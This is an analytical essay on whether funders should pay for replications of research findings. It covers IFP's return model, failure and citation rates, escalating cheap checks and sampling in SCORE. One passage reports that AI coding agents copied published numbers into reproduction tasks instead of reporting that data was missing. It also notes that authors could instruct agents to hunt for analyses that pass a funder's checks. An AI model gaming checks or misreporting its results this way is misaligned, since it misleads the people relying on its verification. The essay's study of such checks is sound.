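IFP values a replication by the research money it saves. When a replication overturns a finding, some scientists who would have built on it do something else instead. The return is the expected saving divided by the cost of the replication, so a return of 1 means replication and new research are equally good uses of money.

For a typical biomedical paper, the calculation goes as follows:

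1. The chance that a replication would overturn the finding is 11%.
2. The paper will get 50 citations over 15 years. If the replication appears three years after the paper, 78% of these, or 39, are still to come.
3. A failed replication reduces citations by about 10% in the first year and 35% after a few years. IFP's results imply an average of about 26% over the remaining years, so a failure averts about 10 citations.
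4. Most citing studies would have been much the same without the finding. IFP's figures put 50 citations at about 1.8 studies' worth of work, so 10 citations represent about 0.36 of a study.
5. A standard NIH grant of $2.4 million produces about eight papers, or one per $300,000. A large project that replicated cancer biology papers spent $52,574 on each, not counting some administration and donated materials, so IFP allows $75,000.

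Return = 0.11 × 0.36 × $300,000 / $75,000 = 0.16

Each dollar spent on replication would save only 16 cents of research, so the funder should spend it on new research instead. The return is much higher for papers that more people will use and that there is more reason to doubt. The middle rows of this table follow from IFP's published returns.

| | Median paper | Influential, less credible than average | Very influential, doubted in its field |
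|---|---|---|---|
| Expected citations over 15 years | 50 | 200 | 600 |
| Chance of overturning the finding | 11% | 20% | 33% |
| Studies' worth of work averted by a failure | 0.36 | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| Expected saving | $12,000 | $102,000 | $583,000 |
| Return | 0.16 | 1.36 | 7.77 |

The work averted rises faster than the citations because a larger share of citations is influential when a paper is highly cited.

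To estimate a replication budget, IFP simulated a large set of papers with a median of about 55 citations and an average failure chance of 11%, assuming that replications appear four years after the original. About 7% of the papers had a return above 1.5, IFP's chosen threshold. The NIH spends about $39 billion a year on research grants, enough for 130,000 papers at $300,000 each. Replicating 7% of those, or about 9,000 papers, would cost $675 million, which is 1.4% of the agency's $48 billion budget.

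The threshold of 1.5 is cautious. About 10% of the papers had a return above 1, and replicating all of those would cost about $975 million, or 2% of the budget. But the simulation treats each paper's future citations and chance of failure as known. A real funder would have to forecast both and would pick some of the wrong papers.

Kennedy's 20% would come to about $9.6 billion, enough for 128,000 replications at $75,000 each, or nearly one for every paper the NIH funds in a year. With IFP's settings, replicating everything would return only about 50 cents for each dollar spent.

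### Is 11% the right failure rate?

IFP based the 11% on 110 reports by the Institute for Replication, which organises researchers to recheck published studies. Matt Clancy, an IFP fellow, judged that 3.5% of the reports overturned a paper's conclusions and another 16.5% substantially weakened them. IFP counted each weakened paper as half an overturned one.

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), the published study of the reports, covers 79 papers in economics, 31 in political science and none in biomedicine, all from journals that require authors to share data and code. The teams mostly reanalysed the original data, so they would have missed any result that was a fluke of the original sample. They found that 72% of significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction, and that every significant result disappeared in only three papers.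 More experienced teams found less robust results, which suggests that less experienced teams missed problems. According to the study, its sample may give an "optimistic upper bound" on reproducibility.

Replications with new data fail far more often. About half of SCORE's failed by the usual criterion. Csaba Szabo's *In defense of direct replication studies* cites a cancer biology project in which 60% of positive findings failed and a Brazilian project in which only 21% of findings replicated. A commenter on the Good Science Project's newsletter argued that IFP should have used a 50% failure rate. That would raise the return from 0.75 to 3.4 for a paper with 200 expected citations.

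Jordan Dworkin, who wrote IFP's analysis, replied that a failed replication often doesn't show that the original paper is a bad foundation to build on. This is a good point, since van Zwet and colleagues found that most exact repeats of a barely significant result would fail, even though the original usually gets the direction of the effect right.

Dworkin also argued that influential papers are less prone to misconduct, so anyone who uses 50% should assume only 50 citations, which brings the return back to about 0.7. This argument is less convincing, because misconduct is only one reason findings fail, and Dougherty and Horne found no link between citations and replication success. For laboratory biology, the right figure is probably between 11% and 50%.

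The formula also ignores replications that fail when the finding is true. Suppose 11% of findings are false, and replications have 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Out of 1,000 replications, about 105 would fail because the finding is false and 89 would fail by chance. Scientists would be discouraged from pursuing nearly as many true findings as false ones. If a third of the findings were false, about 317 replications would fail correctly and 67 by chance. A funder that replicates findings it has little reason to doubt therefore needs larger, more expensive replications to limit chance failures, which further lowers an already poor return.

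### How much failed replications reduce citations

The savings also depend on scientists changing what they do after a replication fails. The best comparison for IFP's average of about 26% is the 14% decline in citations that Clark and colleagues estimated in psychology. With that figure, the return on replicating the 200-citation paper drops from 1.36 to 0.73, so the replication is no longer worthwhile. The decline grew over time, but the study was observational, so other criticism of the same papers may have caused some of it. Clark and colleagues counted both critical and favourable citations, so the fall in favourable ones was probably larger.

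Even a very strong failure to replicate may have little effect on how often the original finding is cited. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* looked at four prominent psychology findings that large multi-laboratory replications had contradicted, and found only a small decline in favourable citations. In Good Science Project's *Back and Forth on the Value of Replication*, Stuart Buck gives the example of a 1975 paper on the illusion of control. A 2021 replication with more than 10,800 participants did not support it. Four years later the replication had 42 citations, while the original was still getting about 200 a year.

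Buck objects that IFP treats this response as fixed when a funder could change it. The NIH could show replication results on a study's page in PubMed, its database of papers, and mark down grant applicants who cite the original without the replication. Dworkin agrees that 35% is not a ceiling. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (Eriksson and Simpson, 2013) gives some experimental support for this. Belief in a refuted finding fell sharply when the failed replication appeared in the same journal as the original, and when the original authors accepted it. A planned trial, *FLoRA-Notify*, will email researchers whose preprints cite replicated studies and check whether they change their references. If these cheap emails work, a funder should probably pay for them before paying for more replications.

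### Confirmations and harm to patients

IFP's formula gives successful replications no value. That is reasonable for academic laboratories, which seldom wait for a replication, but a drug company may refuse to start a project until someone confirms the biology behind it. For that company, as for the education ministry when it doubts a finding, a replication is valuable only if it succeeds.

Leaving out harm to patients matters more. IFP's formula counts only research money, even though IFP describes the fraudulent DECREASE trials, which made a harmful treatment before surgery look beneficial and may have led to tens of thousands of deaths. Suppose one trial leads 50,000 patients a year to get a treatment, and each loses 0.01 of a quality-adjusted life year if the trial is wrong. At $150,000 per quality-adjusted life year, the harm is worth $75 million a year. If a failed replication moved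 10% of those patients to a better treatment for one year, it would prevent $7.5 million of that harm. With an 11% chance of overturning the trial, the expected saving is $825,000, compared with $12,000 in research money for a median paper. Replicating a clinical trial usually costs far more than $75,000, but IFP's returns are a poor guide to whether the replication is worth funding.

Davis-Stober and colleagues add that early, conflicting reports about a treatment can make the public less willing to accept it. That is another reason to pay for a definitive answer before millions of people receive the treatment.

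### Which input matters most

Most of the inputs multiply together, so doubling the chance of failure doubles the return. How much each input matters depends on how widely it could vary. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time for the paper with a return of 1.36.

| Input | IFP's value | Range | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected citations | 200 | 50 to 600 | 0.29 to 4.7 |
| Cost relative to a new paper | 25% | 100% to 10% | 0.34 to 3.4 |
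| Chance of overturning the finding | 20% | 11% to 50% | 0.75 to 3.4 |
| Average fall in later citations | About 26% | 14% to 35% | 0.73 to 1.8 |
| Delay before the replication appears | 3 years | 6 to 2 years | 0.71 to about 1.6 |

Expected citations matter most, and a funder can select papers for them, as well as for cheap replication. But it can't choose how unreliable the literature is, so the failure rate is the most important unknown in setting the total budget. Suppose a replication would overturn half of all papers, whatever their influence. With IFP's other settings, about 40% of papers would then have a return above 1, and replicating them would cost roughly $4 billion, or 8% of the NIH budget. Even under this pessimistic assumption, only large benefits outside research, such as those to patients, could justify spending 20%.

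Delay looks less important in the table, but Buck and Dworkin disagree about it. Buck points to a 2006 Alzheimer's paper, probably fraudulent, that has more than 3,600 citations. He argues that citations can understate an old paper's influence, because people cite the later work that grew out of it. Dworkin put the paper's approximate figures into his model and got a return of 59 for a replication after three years, 39 after five and 9 after ten. Those returns rely on hindsight, since nobody knew in 2009 that the paper would reach 3,600 citations. Dworkin adds that once hundreds of studies have built on a finding, one failed replication is unlikely to change many minds, and it may be better to replicate the later studies. Buck largely accepts this.

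### The case for spending on new research

Some scientists think that new studies already do most of what replications would do. Mike Rossner, a consultant on image integrity and former journal editor, argues in *NIH-funded replication studies are not the answer to the reproducibility crisis* that laboratories and companies quickly test important findings by trying to build on them. He expects that by the time the NIH has chosen a study and a replication has failed, the people who care will already know that the finding does not hold up. He also doubts that the NIH could find enough skilled replicators. He would rather prevent unreliable papers, for example by screening images and statistics before publication and by paying researchers to repeat their own experiments.

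Laboratories rarely publish such failures, which weakens this argument. If ten laboratories each spend $50,000 discovering that a method doesn't work, without telling the others, they waste $500,000 when one public replication might have cost $75,000. Rossner's point about timing still holds when the only users are a few well-connected companies. His preference for prevention also exposes a gap in IFP's analysis. IFP compares replication with the average new study but doesn't examine whether better screening would save more.

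Simulations give some support to prevention. In the model in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), laboratories that cut corners publish more, so their habits spread. Replication slows the decline in care but does not stop it, even at a replication rate of 50%. In *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (2015), McElreath and Smaldino found that repeated replication gradually separates true hypotheses from false ones, but that the problems that make original studies unreliable also make replications unreliable. In their model, lowering the false-positive rate and testing more plausible hypotheses improved reliability most.

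Others argue that a new study teaches more than a repeat. The statistician Andrew Gelman accepts that a replication may deserve less credit as an intellectual product because it takes less creativity, but notes that it may be better evidence because the replicators can control the design and analysis more tightly. He suggests imagining that the large, preregistered replication came first and the small original second, in which case few people would trust the original more. Buck, in Good Science Project's *New Article in Harvard Data Science Review*, adds that attempting a replication shows whether a field describes its methods well enough for anyone to build on them. No paper in the cancer biology project, which he had funded, described its methods that well.

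### The case for replicating first

At the other extreme, some people want a replication before anyone builds on a finding. *Report on reproducibility in condensed matter physics* (2025) recommends that funders pay to verify high-profile claims, particularly those they rely on when deciding which follow-up research to support. If a $2.4 million grant rests entirely on one finding, and a $75,000 replication would reliably show whether that finding is false, the replication pays for itself when the chance that it is false is above about 3%. This threshold is far lower than for a typical paper, because the funder knows that the follow-up depends on the finding and can refuse to pay for it. The main drawback is that waiting for the replication delays good projects as well as bad ones.

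Szabo proposes that leading journals guarantee peer review to authors who submit an independent replication of one key experiment before publication. He estimates that the replication would cost $40,000 to $60,000, for a paper that may have cost $500,000 to $1 million. Authors could choose whether to take part, but the incentive would be strong at journals that reject more than 90% of papers without review.

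Stephan Lewandowsky and Klaus Oberauer tested a stricter version of this idea in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*. They simulated a scientific community that runs 100 experiments, each with a 9% chance of testing a real effect. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, about 12 results are significant, roughly 7 true and 5 false. In one version, researchers replicate every significant result and publish only those that replicate. In the other, they publish every significant result, and the community replicates only those that attract interest. The simulation gives each finding a random citation count drawn from the distribution in psychology, and findings above about the 90th percentile usually count as interesting.

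Both versions found the same number of true and interesting effects, but replicating everything first took about ten more experiments, or 10% of the total effort. When a good theory guided the experiments, more of them produced significant results, and the extra effort rose to nearly 40%. It reached 50% or more when researchers also replicated convincing evidence that an effect was absent.

Replication Index's *Robust Science with Low Replicability?* (2020) objects that Lewandowsky and Oberauer's model assumes honest researchers and well-powered studies, the conditions under which replication matters least. The objection is only partly fair, because they also ran versions with a false-positive rate of 20%, with researchers who kept adding participants until a result was significant, and with fraud in the first round. Publishing first still required fewer experiments in the first two versions,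 although more of the successfully replicated effects were false. They did not compare the two policies under fraud, since a fraudster could fake the replication too.

A bigger problem is that the model counts only experiments and leaves out the cost of building on false findings that nobody replicates. IFP's figures give a rough idea of that cost. Ten extra replications at $75,000 each would cost $750,000. About 39% of the significant findings in the simulation are false, so those replications would stop about four false findings. A median biomedical paper leads to about 1.8 studies' worth of later work, or $540,000, and a failed replication before publication would prevent all of it. The ten replications would therefore save about $2.1 million, which makes replicating first the better policy. If only 11% of the findings were false, they would save about $590,000, less than they cost. The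 break-even point is about 14%, before counting the delay to true findings. The break-even point would be higher in psychology, where papers get fewer citations.

To address this danger, Lewandowsky and Oberauer propose that journals publish unreplicated findings provisionally, with an embargo of perhaps a year on citations and media coverage, and invite other laboratories to replicate them. Successful replicators would become co-authors, and a failed replication would lead to a public withdrawal. The embargo would prevent much of the waste if scientists respected it, but it would also slow work on true findings. And if nobody tried to replicate a finding within the year, it would enter the permanent literature with a note saying so.

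*When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) presents an economic model of a narrower decision: how to divide a fixed budget for follow-up studies among many policies that have each had one trial. It ranks the policies by an "A-value", which reflects both how inconclusive a result is and how much uncertainty remains. When the budget covers ten follow-ups, this ranking can select different policies from those with the largest p-values or the largest standard errors, and some of the disagreements are worth up to $168,000 in break-even research costs. The rule's worst-case shortfall against the best possible rule roughly halves when the number of policies quadruples. A funder could use the rule to spend a replication budget well, but would need something like IFP's calculation to decide how large that budget should be.

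## Running cheap checks first and escalating

IFP's calculation compares a $75,000 replication with a new study, but a funder can often learn something about a finding for a few dollars first. If the reminder trial's code doesn't reproduce the paper's 4-point gain, the funder should find out why before anyone recruits hundreds of pupils at another school. It makes sense to start with the cheapest check and move to a more expensive one only if the finding still seems to need it.

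| Check, from cheapest to dearest | A problem it could catch in the reminder trial | A problem it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for impossible numbers | A p-value that doesn't match the test statistic | Wrong numbers that agree with each other |
| Rerunning the code | Code that gives a gain of 2 points, not 4 | A bug that gives the same wrong answer every time |
| Rebuilding the analysis from the paper's description | Code that drops absent pupils when the paper doesn't mention it | A poor analysis that the paper describes accurately |
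| Robustness checks | A gain that appears only if the analyst leaves out pupils who changed class | A fluke in this sample of pupils |
| Replication by another team | A fluke in the original sample | A flaw both studies share, such as teachers knowing who got reminders |

### Checking the numbers and rerunning the code

Some errors are visible in the paper itself. If 20 pupils each rate the reminders with a whole number, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so an average of 3.47 is impossible. A program called statcheck looks for test results whose numbers are inconsistent. If the reminder paper gave a test statistic of 2.83 with 198 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.0005, statcheck would flag it, because the first two numbers imply a p-value of about 0.005. Such screening takes almost no time, but it raises false alarms. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors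 in psychology* had to correct statcheck's false alarms by hand.

Rerunning the code is possible only if the authors share it along with their data. SCORE's researchers found data for only 24% of 600 papers, and both data and code for 20%, according to Western University's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* Sharing has probably become more common since those papers appeared, because the proportion of the journals requiring it rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in 2025.

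SCORE's teams tried to reproduce 143 papers. They matched the published result at least approximately for 74% of the papers and exactly for 54%, the Center for Open Science reports. When the teams had the authors' data and code, those rates were 91% and 77%. When they had to reconstruct the dataset from public sources such as census records, the rates fell to 38% and 11%.

In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, the study behind IFP's 11% failure rate, Brodeur and colleagues reproduced more than 85% of the claims. But a claim can reproduce even when the code contains errors. The abstract of an earlier version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *350+ coauthors study reproducibility in economics* (2024), reports coding errors in about 25% of studies, not counting minor problems such as missing software packages. Rerunning the code repeats such errors,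 so someone also has to read it.

AI coding agents, which are language models that can run programs and fix what breaks, can now do much of this work. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the data and code from 54 papers and asked them to reproduce 221 results. Anthropic's Claude Code got 93.4% of the results right. OpenAI's Codex got 62.1% right, and often failed because it couldn't get old code to run. Both used models from early 2026 that their makers have since replaced.

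Alizadeh and colleagues had already checked by hand that all but ten of these results reproduced, so nearly every wrong answer was the agent's error. Claude Code got every result right for 78% of the papers. A funder that rejected a paper whenever the agent missed a single result would have rejected the other 22% for no good reason.

The remaining ten results could not be reproduced because data or code was missing. Both agents recognised this in all ten cases when they had only the available data and code. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents tended to copy the published numbers. A funder should therefore withhold the paper's results from the agent and compare the numbers separately. It should also remove titles and author names. On an older set of 28 social science papers, both agents scored 100% when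 they could see this information, but 89% and 77% when they couldn't.

*PaperRepro* (2026) describes a system that reruns a paper's code for about $1.67 per paper with GPT-4o. In a small test, it got the code running for 72% of papers. At that price, most of the expense is likely to be the time people spend investigating the failures.

### Rebuilding the analysis and trying others

If the code is missing or suspect, someone can write new code from the paper's description. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, had AI agents do this for 48 economics and political science papers that people had already reproduced. The agents got the data and a description of the methods, but no results. Depending on the agent, 75% to 91% of the regression coefficients had the same sign as the originals, while guessing that every coefficient was positive would have been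 right 68% of the time. For the best agent, over 80% of estimates fell within the original 95% confidence interval.

Many of the misses seem to have come from gaps in the papers. In one case, the data coded Democrats as 200, but this wasn't in the paper, and an agent guessed 100. Kohler and colleagues used a language model to trace the causes, and human auditors confirmed only 33 of the 49 explanations they checked, so it is unclear how often gaps in the papers were the cause. The agents were also inconsistent. When the same agent repeated a task, 25% to 32% of the paired estimates differed by more than about two of the original standard errors. One mismatch is therefore weak evidence against a paper, and a funder should have the agent try several times.

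Aczel and colleagues (2026) checked robustness for SCORE in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. At least five people reanalysed the data from each of 100 studies in whatever way they thought best. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect, which for the reminder trial would mean a gain between 3.5 and 4.5 points. Another 23% came within 0.2 standard deviations, or between 2 and 6 points. Even so, 74% led to the same conclusion as the original, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite.

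The economics and political science reanalyses stayed closer to the original results, with a median effect 99% as large as the published one. This may be partly because those teams usually modified the original code, while SCORE's analysts made all their own choices.

SCORE's robustness checks took 507 analysts several years, according to Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*. Their own reanalyses used language models and cost at most $25 per study, with five runs limited to $5 each. For 82 studies that people had also reanalysed, the main model's reanalyses matched the original conclusion 95% of the time, compared with 83% for people's.

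The model's agreement with the published results could be a weakness in a robustness check, because an analyst who copies the original's choices will rarely discover that the result depends on them. The model's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones and only 0.11 with those of the human analysts. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that their instructions may have kept the model closer to the paper's own approach. The share of close matches was 24% with or without the methods section, so hiding it didn't help much. A funder would probably do better to request several analyses that differ in specified ways, such as which pupils they include.

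The instructions given to agents can also make their checks less accurate. Alizadeh and colleagues told their agents to try defensible alternatives and pick the ones closest to the published results. On the ten impossible tasks, Claude Code's accuracy dropped to 70% and Codex's to 60%, as the agents filled the gaps with numbers from the paper. Authors could give an agent similar instructions before submission, telling it to search for any analysis that will pass a funder's checks.

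IFP allows $75,000 for a replication, 3,000 times Holtdirk and colleagues' $25 limit, and a replication can take years. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) uses 39 papers that people replicated for SCORE to test whether agents can also carry out replications. Using agents could reduce the cost when suitable new data are already available.

### A ladder with eight levels

Much checking is wasted because nobody records it. A reader may have tested the code or found a mistake in a table without telling anyone. In *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026), two applied mathematicians at Johns Hopkins University propose a shared record in which each check applies to a specific claim in a specific version of a paper. They sort checks into eight levels so that many superficial endorsements can't outweigh one detailed audit.

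| Level | What someone does | What they can then state |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Relevance note | Identifies the topic and audience | Who might need the work |
| 1. Comprehension | Works out the claims, assumptions and limits | What the paper argues |
| 2. Claim check | Checks one citation, figure or step | That this part holds up or doesn't |
| 3. Technical audit | Examines the methods, statistics or proof in depth | Which parts they audited, and how |
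| 4. Artifact execution | Runs the code or inspects the data | What the supplied files produce |
| 5. Reproduction | Recreates the results from much the same data and procedure | Whether the analysis reproduces |
| 6. Independent replication | Tests the claim with new evidence | Whether the finding holds in that setting |
| 7. Downstream validation | Uses or extends the result successfully | That it proved useful or valid there |

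Screening for impossible numbers would be level 2, rerunning the code level 4 and rebuilding the analysis level 5. Robustness checks have no level and would have to go under technical audit. The levels measure depth, and a deeper check is not always more expensive. A careful audit of the statistics at level 3 could take an expert days, while an agent can run the code at level 4 for less than $2. Zong and Zhang therefore propose a separate score for deciding which check to do next.

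They anticipate the objection that one ladder can't suit every science, and would let each field define what evidence it needs at each level. The top level, successful use, seems more doubtful. A school that has happily used reminders for five years has shown that they are convenient, but it may not know whether they raise scores. A funder shouldn't treat successful use as stronger evidence than a replication unless the use would have visibly failed if the finding were false.

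### Deciding whether to pay for the next check

Suppose a funder has 1,000 findings, 300 of them false. Rerunning the code costs $50 per finding, including labor, and rejects 40% of the false findings and 5% of the true ones.

| | False | True | Total | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rerun | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Rejected | 120 | 35 | 155 | 77% |
| Remaining | 180 | 665 | 845 | 21% |

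For $50,000, the funder has removed 155 findings that would have cost $11.6 million to replicate, but replicating the other 845 would still cost over $63 million. The funder should apply the value of information to each further check, paying for it only if the result could change what someone does and that change is worth more than the check costs.

Suppose each finding informs one school district's decision about a purchase that will gain the district $300,000 if the finding is true and lose it $300,000 if the finding is false. The district will buy if it thinks the finding is more than 50% likely to be true. Without any check, that probability is 70%, so buying has an expected gain of $120,000. If the district buys only when the finding passes the rerun, the expected gain rises by $25,500 to $145,500, before subtracting the rerun's $50 cost.

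A finding that passes is 79% likely to be true. Replicating it with 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate would be worth about $37,000, roughly half what the replication would cost, so the district should buy without one. A replication would be worth paying for only if the stakes were at least about $600,000.

A check between the two can change this. Suppose the funder could pay $500 for a robustness check that rejects 30% of false findings and 10% of true ones. Of the 845 findings, it would reject 54 false ones and about 67 true ones. A finding that failed would still be 55% likely to be true, so the check alone wouldn't stop the district from buying it. But replicating a finding that failed would be worth about $111,000, compared with $25,000 for one that passed. The funder could therefore replicate only the failures, at a cost of $9 million for about 120 replications. After paying for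 the replications, the expected gain is about $5,000 for each finding that went through the $500 check.

Replicating one of the 155 findings that failed the rerun would be worth about $49,000, which is also less than it costs. The funder can still ask the authors what went wrong.

These figures generously assume that every finding comes with data and code, and that a rerun is good at separating false findings from true ones. If only 200 findings had data and code, as in SCORE's sample, the rerun would reject 24 false findings and 7 true ones, and 28% of the remaining 969 would still be false. Missing data don't make a finding false, so the funder shouldn't reject the other 800, but it can require data and code from the projects it pays for.

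### How well one check predicts another

SCORE's evidence suggests that cheap checks are poor at predicting which findings will replicate. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues compared how claims did on reproduction, robustness and replication. The correlations between pairs of these measures were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. In the example with 1,000 findings, the correlation between passing the rerun and replicating would be about 0.36, higher than all three. Suppose the rerun instead rejected 15% of false findings and 10% of true ones. It would then remove 45 false findings and 70 true ones, and 29% of the rest would still be false.

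The correlations are uncertain. Abatayo and colleagues warn that the one between reproduction and robustness is probably inaccurate, because whether a claim had reproduced partly determined whether SCORE tested its robustness. Chance also affects every replication, which weakens any correlation with the results. Still, it is plausible that the measures have little to do with each other. Economics had one of the highest reproduction rates in SCORE, at 70%, and the lowest replication rate, at 43%. Education had the lowest reproduction rate, at 25%, and the highest replication rate, at 63%, though the margins of error are wide. Western University suggests that economics papers may reproduce well because the field's journals are more likely to require data and code, which make an analysis easier to repeat but don't affect whether the effect is real.

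One psychology finding passed reproduction and robustness checks but then failed to replicate. In 2011, Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar reported that papers whose authors didn't share their data contained more statistical errors. *Data sharing upon request* reproduced the result from the original data. The result also held in most alternative analyses, although it depended on some choices, such as whether to count a paper's serious errors or only record whether it had any. It did not hold in another set of papers. A funder that had stopped after the robustness checks would have had good reason to believe the finding.

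A cheap check can also fail for reasons that don't matter. In *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges*, researchers tried to reproduce 25 psychology articles whose authors had shared their data. At first, 16 of them had at least one number off by more than 10%, mostly because the authors hadn't explained their analysis clearly. With the authors' help, the researchers fully reproduced 6 of the 16. In the end, 37 of the 789 numbers they checked were still wrong, but none of the errors seemed to affect a conclusion. Rejecting all 16 articles at the start would therefore have caught no false claims that the researchers could identify. Before rejecting a finding because a rerun failed, a funder should write to the authors and consider whether the corrected number would change what anyone does.

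## Choosing some targets at random to learn the overall failure rate

A funder that has followed these steps will mostly replicate findings that are important, doubtful and affordable, so it will learn little about the rest of the pool. To learn the overall failure rate, it has to choose some targets at random. That rate was the biggest unknown in setting IFP's replication budget, and the funder also needs it to correct forecasts in an unfamiliar field.

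Choosing targets non-randomly changes what the failure rate measures. Picking doubtful findings raises the rate. Picking findings from studies that are easy to repeat could raise or lower it. So could letting volunteer teams choose, since some may pick results they distrust and others may pick results they hope to build on. Nobody can work out afterwards how much each of these choices changed the rate.

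### How SCORE's sample stopped being random

SCORE's organisers sampled at random for as long as they could. They aimed to collect 30,000 papers, drew 3,900 at random, balanced by journal and year, and made 1,500 of those eligible for replication. The mix of disciplines hardly changed through these steps. Then they had to match papers with teams that had the right skills, enough money and an interest in the study. Tyner and colleagues write in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that "random sampling is lost" at this step. Teams started replications of 198 papers and completed 164.

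| Discipline | Share of the 3,900 papers | Share of the 164 replicated papers | Replicated, out of those eligible | Replication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 24.4% | 35.4% | 58 of 369 | 49.0% |
| Business | 19.6% | 22.0% | 36 of 294 | 47.2% |
| Economics | 17.3% | 14.6% | 24 of 255 | 42.5% |
| Political science | 14.1% | 9.1% | 15 of 212 | 52.0% |
| Sociology | 13.2% | 11.0% | 18 of 198 | 51.1% |
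| Education | 11.4% | 7.9% | 13 of 172 | 63.1% |

An eligible psychology paper was more than twice as likely to get a replication as an eligible political science paper. This difference had little effect on the overall rate, which was 49.3% before weighting and 49.8% after weighting each discipline by its share of the original 3,900 papers.

Reweighting can't correct for which papers the teams chose within each discipline. A psychology team might well prefer an online experiment to a study that follows children for ten years, and Tyner and colleagues point out that expensive studies could plausibly be more replicable, less replicable or no different. The 95% confidence interval around the 49.3% estimate (43.8% to 54.7%) doesn't account for this selection, because it treats the 164 papers as a random sample. If the other 1,336 eligible papers would replicate only 40% of the time, the rate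 for all 1,500 would be 41%, which is below the interval.

The rate also depends on whether it is counted by paper or by claim. The 49.3% gives every paper equal weight. But SCORE tested several claims from some papers, and 55.1% of all 274 claims replicated, so claims from those papers must have replicated more often than the rest. Counting by claim makes sense unless a paper's claims tend to succeed or fail together, in which case counting by paper does.

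The choice of criterion matters far more. The lowest of SCORE's thirteen rates, 28.6%, comes from counting a success only when the original estimate lies within the replication's confidence interval. A replication that finds a clear but smaller effect can fail this test. The highest, 74.8%, comes from combining the original and the replication and checking whether the joint result is significant, so the original's positive result counts towards its own confirmation. López-Nicolás later combined the pairs using methods that correct for bias in the original, and rejected the hypothesis of no effect for between 59.2% and 81.3% of them, depending on the method. A funder should therefore choose its criterion before any results arrive.

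Finally, SCORE replicated only positive results. This excluded fairly few of the papers' claims, since 89.6% of the 3,066 claims in a subsample of 200 papers were statistically significant. But because significant estimates tend to be too high, some decline in effect sizes was inevitable in the replications.

The 49.3% therefore estimates the chance that a positive claim reaches significance again in a replication about as large as SCORE's, given that the claim comes from a fairly prominent journal and from a paper that some team was able and willing to replicate.

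### How earlier projects sampled

Earlier projects each measured something different. *Two years into the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative* (Neves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2020) compared eight of them, including the five below. The ranges come from using more than one criterion.

| Project | Where the studies came from | Result chosen from each paper | Replication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | Three psychology journals, 2008 | Usually the last study | 36–47% |
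| Economics (2016) | Two economics journals, 2011–14 | The main result | 61–78% |
| Social science (2018) | *Nature* and *Science*, 2010–15 | Usually the first study | 57–67% |
| Experimental philosophy (2018) | Most-cited papers and some random ones, 2003–15 | Usually the first study | 70–78% |
| Many Labs (2014) | The organisers' choice | The organisers' choice | 76–85% |

This table doesn't show that philosophers' experiments are more reliable than psychologists'. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* raises the possibility that researchers put their more robust findings first, in which case taking the last study would lower psychology's rate. The type of result also matters. According to *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026), 47% of simple effects in the 2015 psychology project replicated, but only 8 of 37 interactions did (22%). An interaction is a claim that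 one thing changes the effect of another, for example that reminders help girls more than boys. A journal that publishes many interactions will look less reliable than one that doesn't, even if its authors are just as careful.

The Brazilian project drew a random sample of the country's biomedical experiments, then kept only those that its volunteer laboratories could carry out and afford. Among experiments using one common method of measuring gene activity, about half of those first selected used animals or cells taken directly from tissue, but only 2 of the 20 in the final sample did. The project's low replication rate of 21% therefore applies mostly to cheaper, simpler experiments.

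In *Eleven years of student replication projects*, Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023) note that none of the big psychology projects they reviewed sampled the literature at random, and suggest asking what each project's rate does estimate. Their own data come from 176 replications by students on a Stanford methods course, who chose studies that interested them and that they could finish in ten weeks. Boyce and colleagues treat the 49% success rate as the chance that a graduate student can repeat a published result well enough to build on it, which is useful for a doctoral supervisor to know. The rate is close to SCORE's, but probably by coincidence, because the students chose studies differently, used smaller samples and judged success subjectively.

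### Why true findings fail

Even with perfect random selection, the failure rate would not equal the share of findings that are false, because true findings can also fail to replicate. *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* (Vu, 2022) shows this with an example that fits the reminder trial. Suppose many teams run the 200-pupil trial and reminders really add 3.5 points, which is 2.5 times the standard error. The trials that reach significance will report about 4.2 points on average, because trials whose samples happen to show too small an effect are excluded. Replicators then choose a sample large enough to detect the published estimate with 90% power. Because the real effect is usually smaller than the published estimate, only 77% of the replications succeed, even though every finding is true.

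The 77% stays the same whether journals publish every result, only significant ones, or mostly null ones. Replication rates cover only original studies with significant results, so they don't depend on how many null results journals reject. A field could end publication bias against null results without changing its replication rate, unless researchers also stopped manipulating their data to reach significance.

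Vu used only the original studies to predict the share of findings that would replicate in two of the projects. Both projects had aimed for an average power of 92%. Vu predicted 60% for economics, and the actual rate was 61%. For psychology, Vu predicted 54%, but only 36% replicated, so psychology probably had further problems, such as selective analysis or poor measurement.

A replication rate also depends on the size of the replications, and so partly on how much the replicators could spend. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimate that a finding with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has a 10% to 25% chance of replicating at its original sample size, depending on the field, which they attribute to low power in the original studies. Large replication projects mostly use bigger samples than the originals, and they calculate that this raised the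 rates of three such projects by 30% to 36%.

### Giving every finding a known chance

A funder can spend most of its money on important findings and still estimate the overall failure rate. To do this, it has to give every finding in the pool a known, nonzero chance of selection and weight each result by the inverse of that chance.

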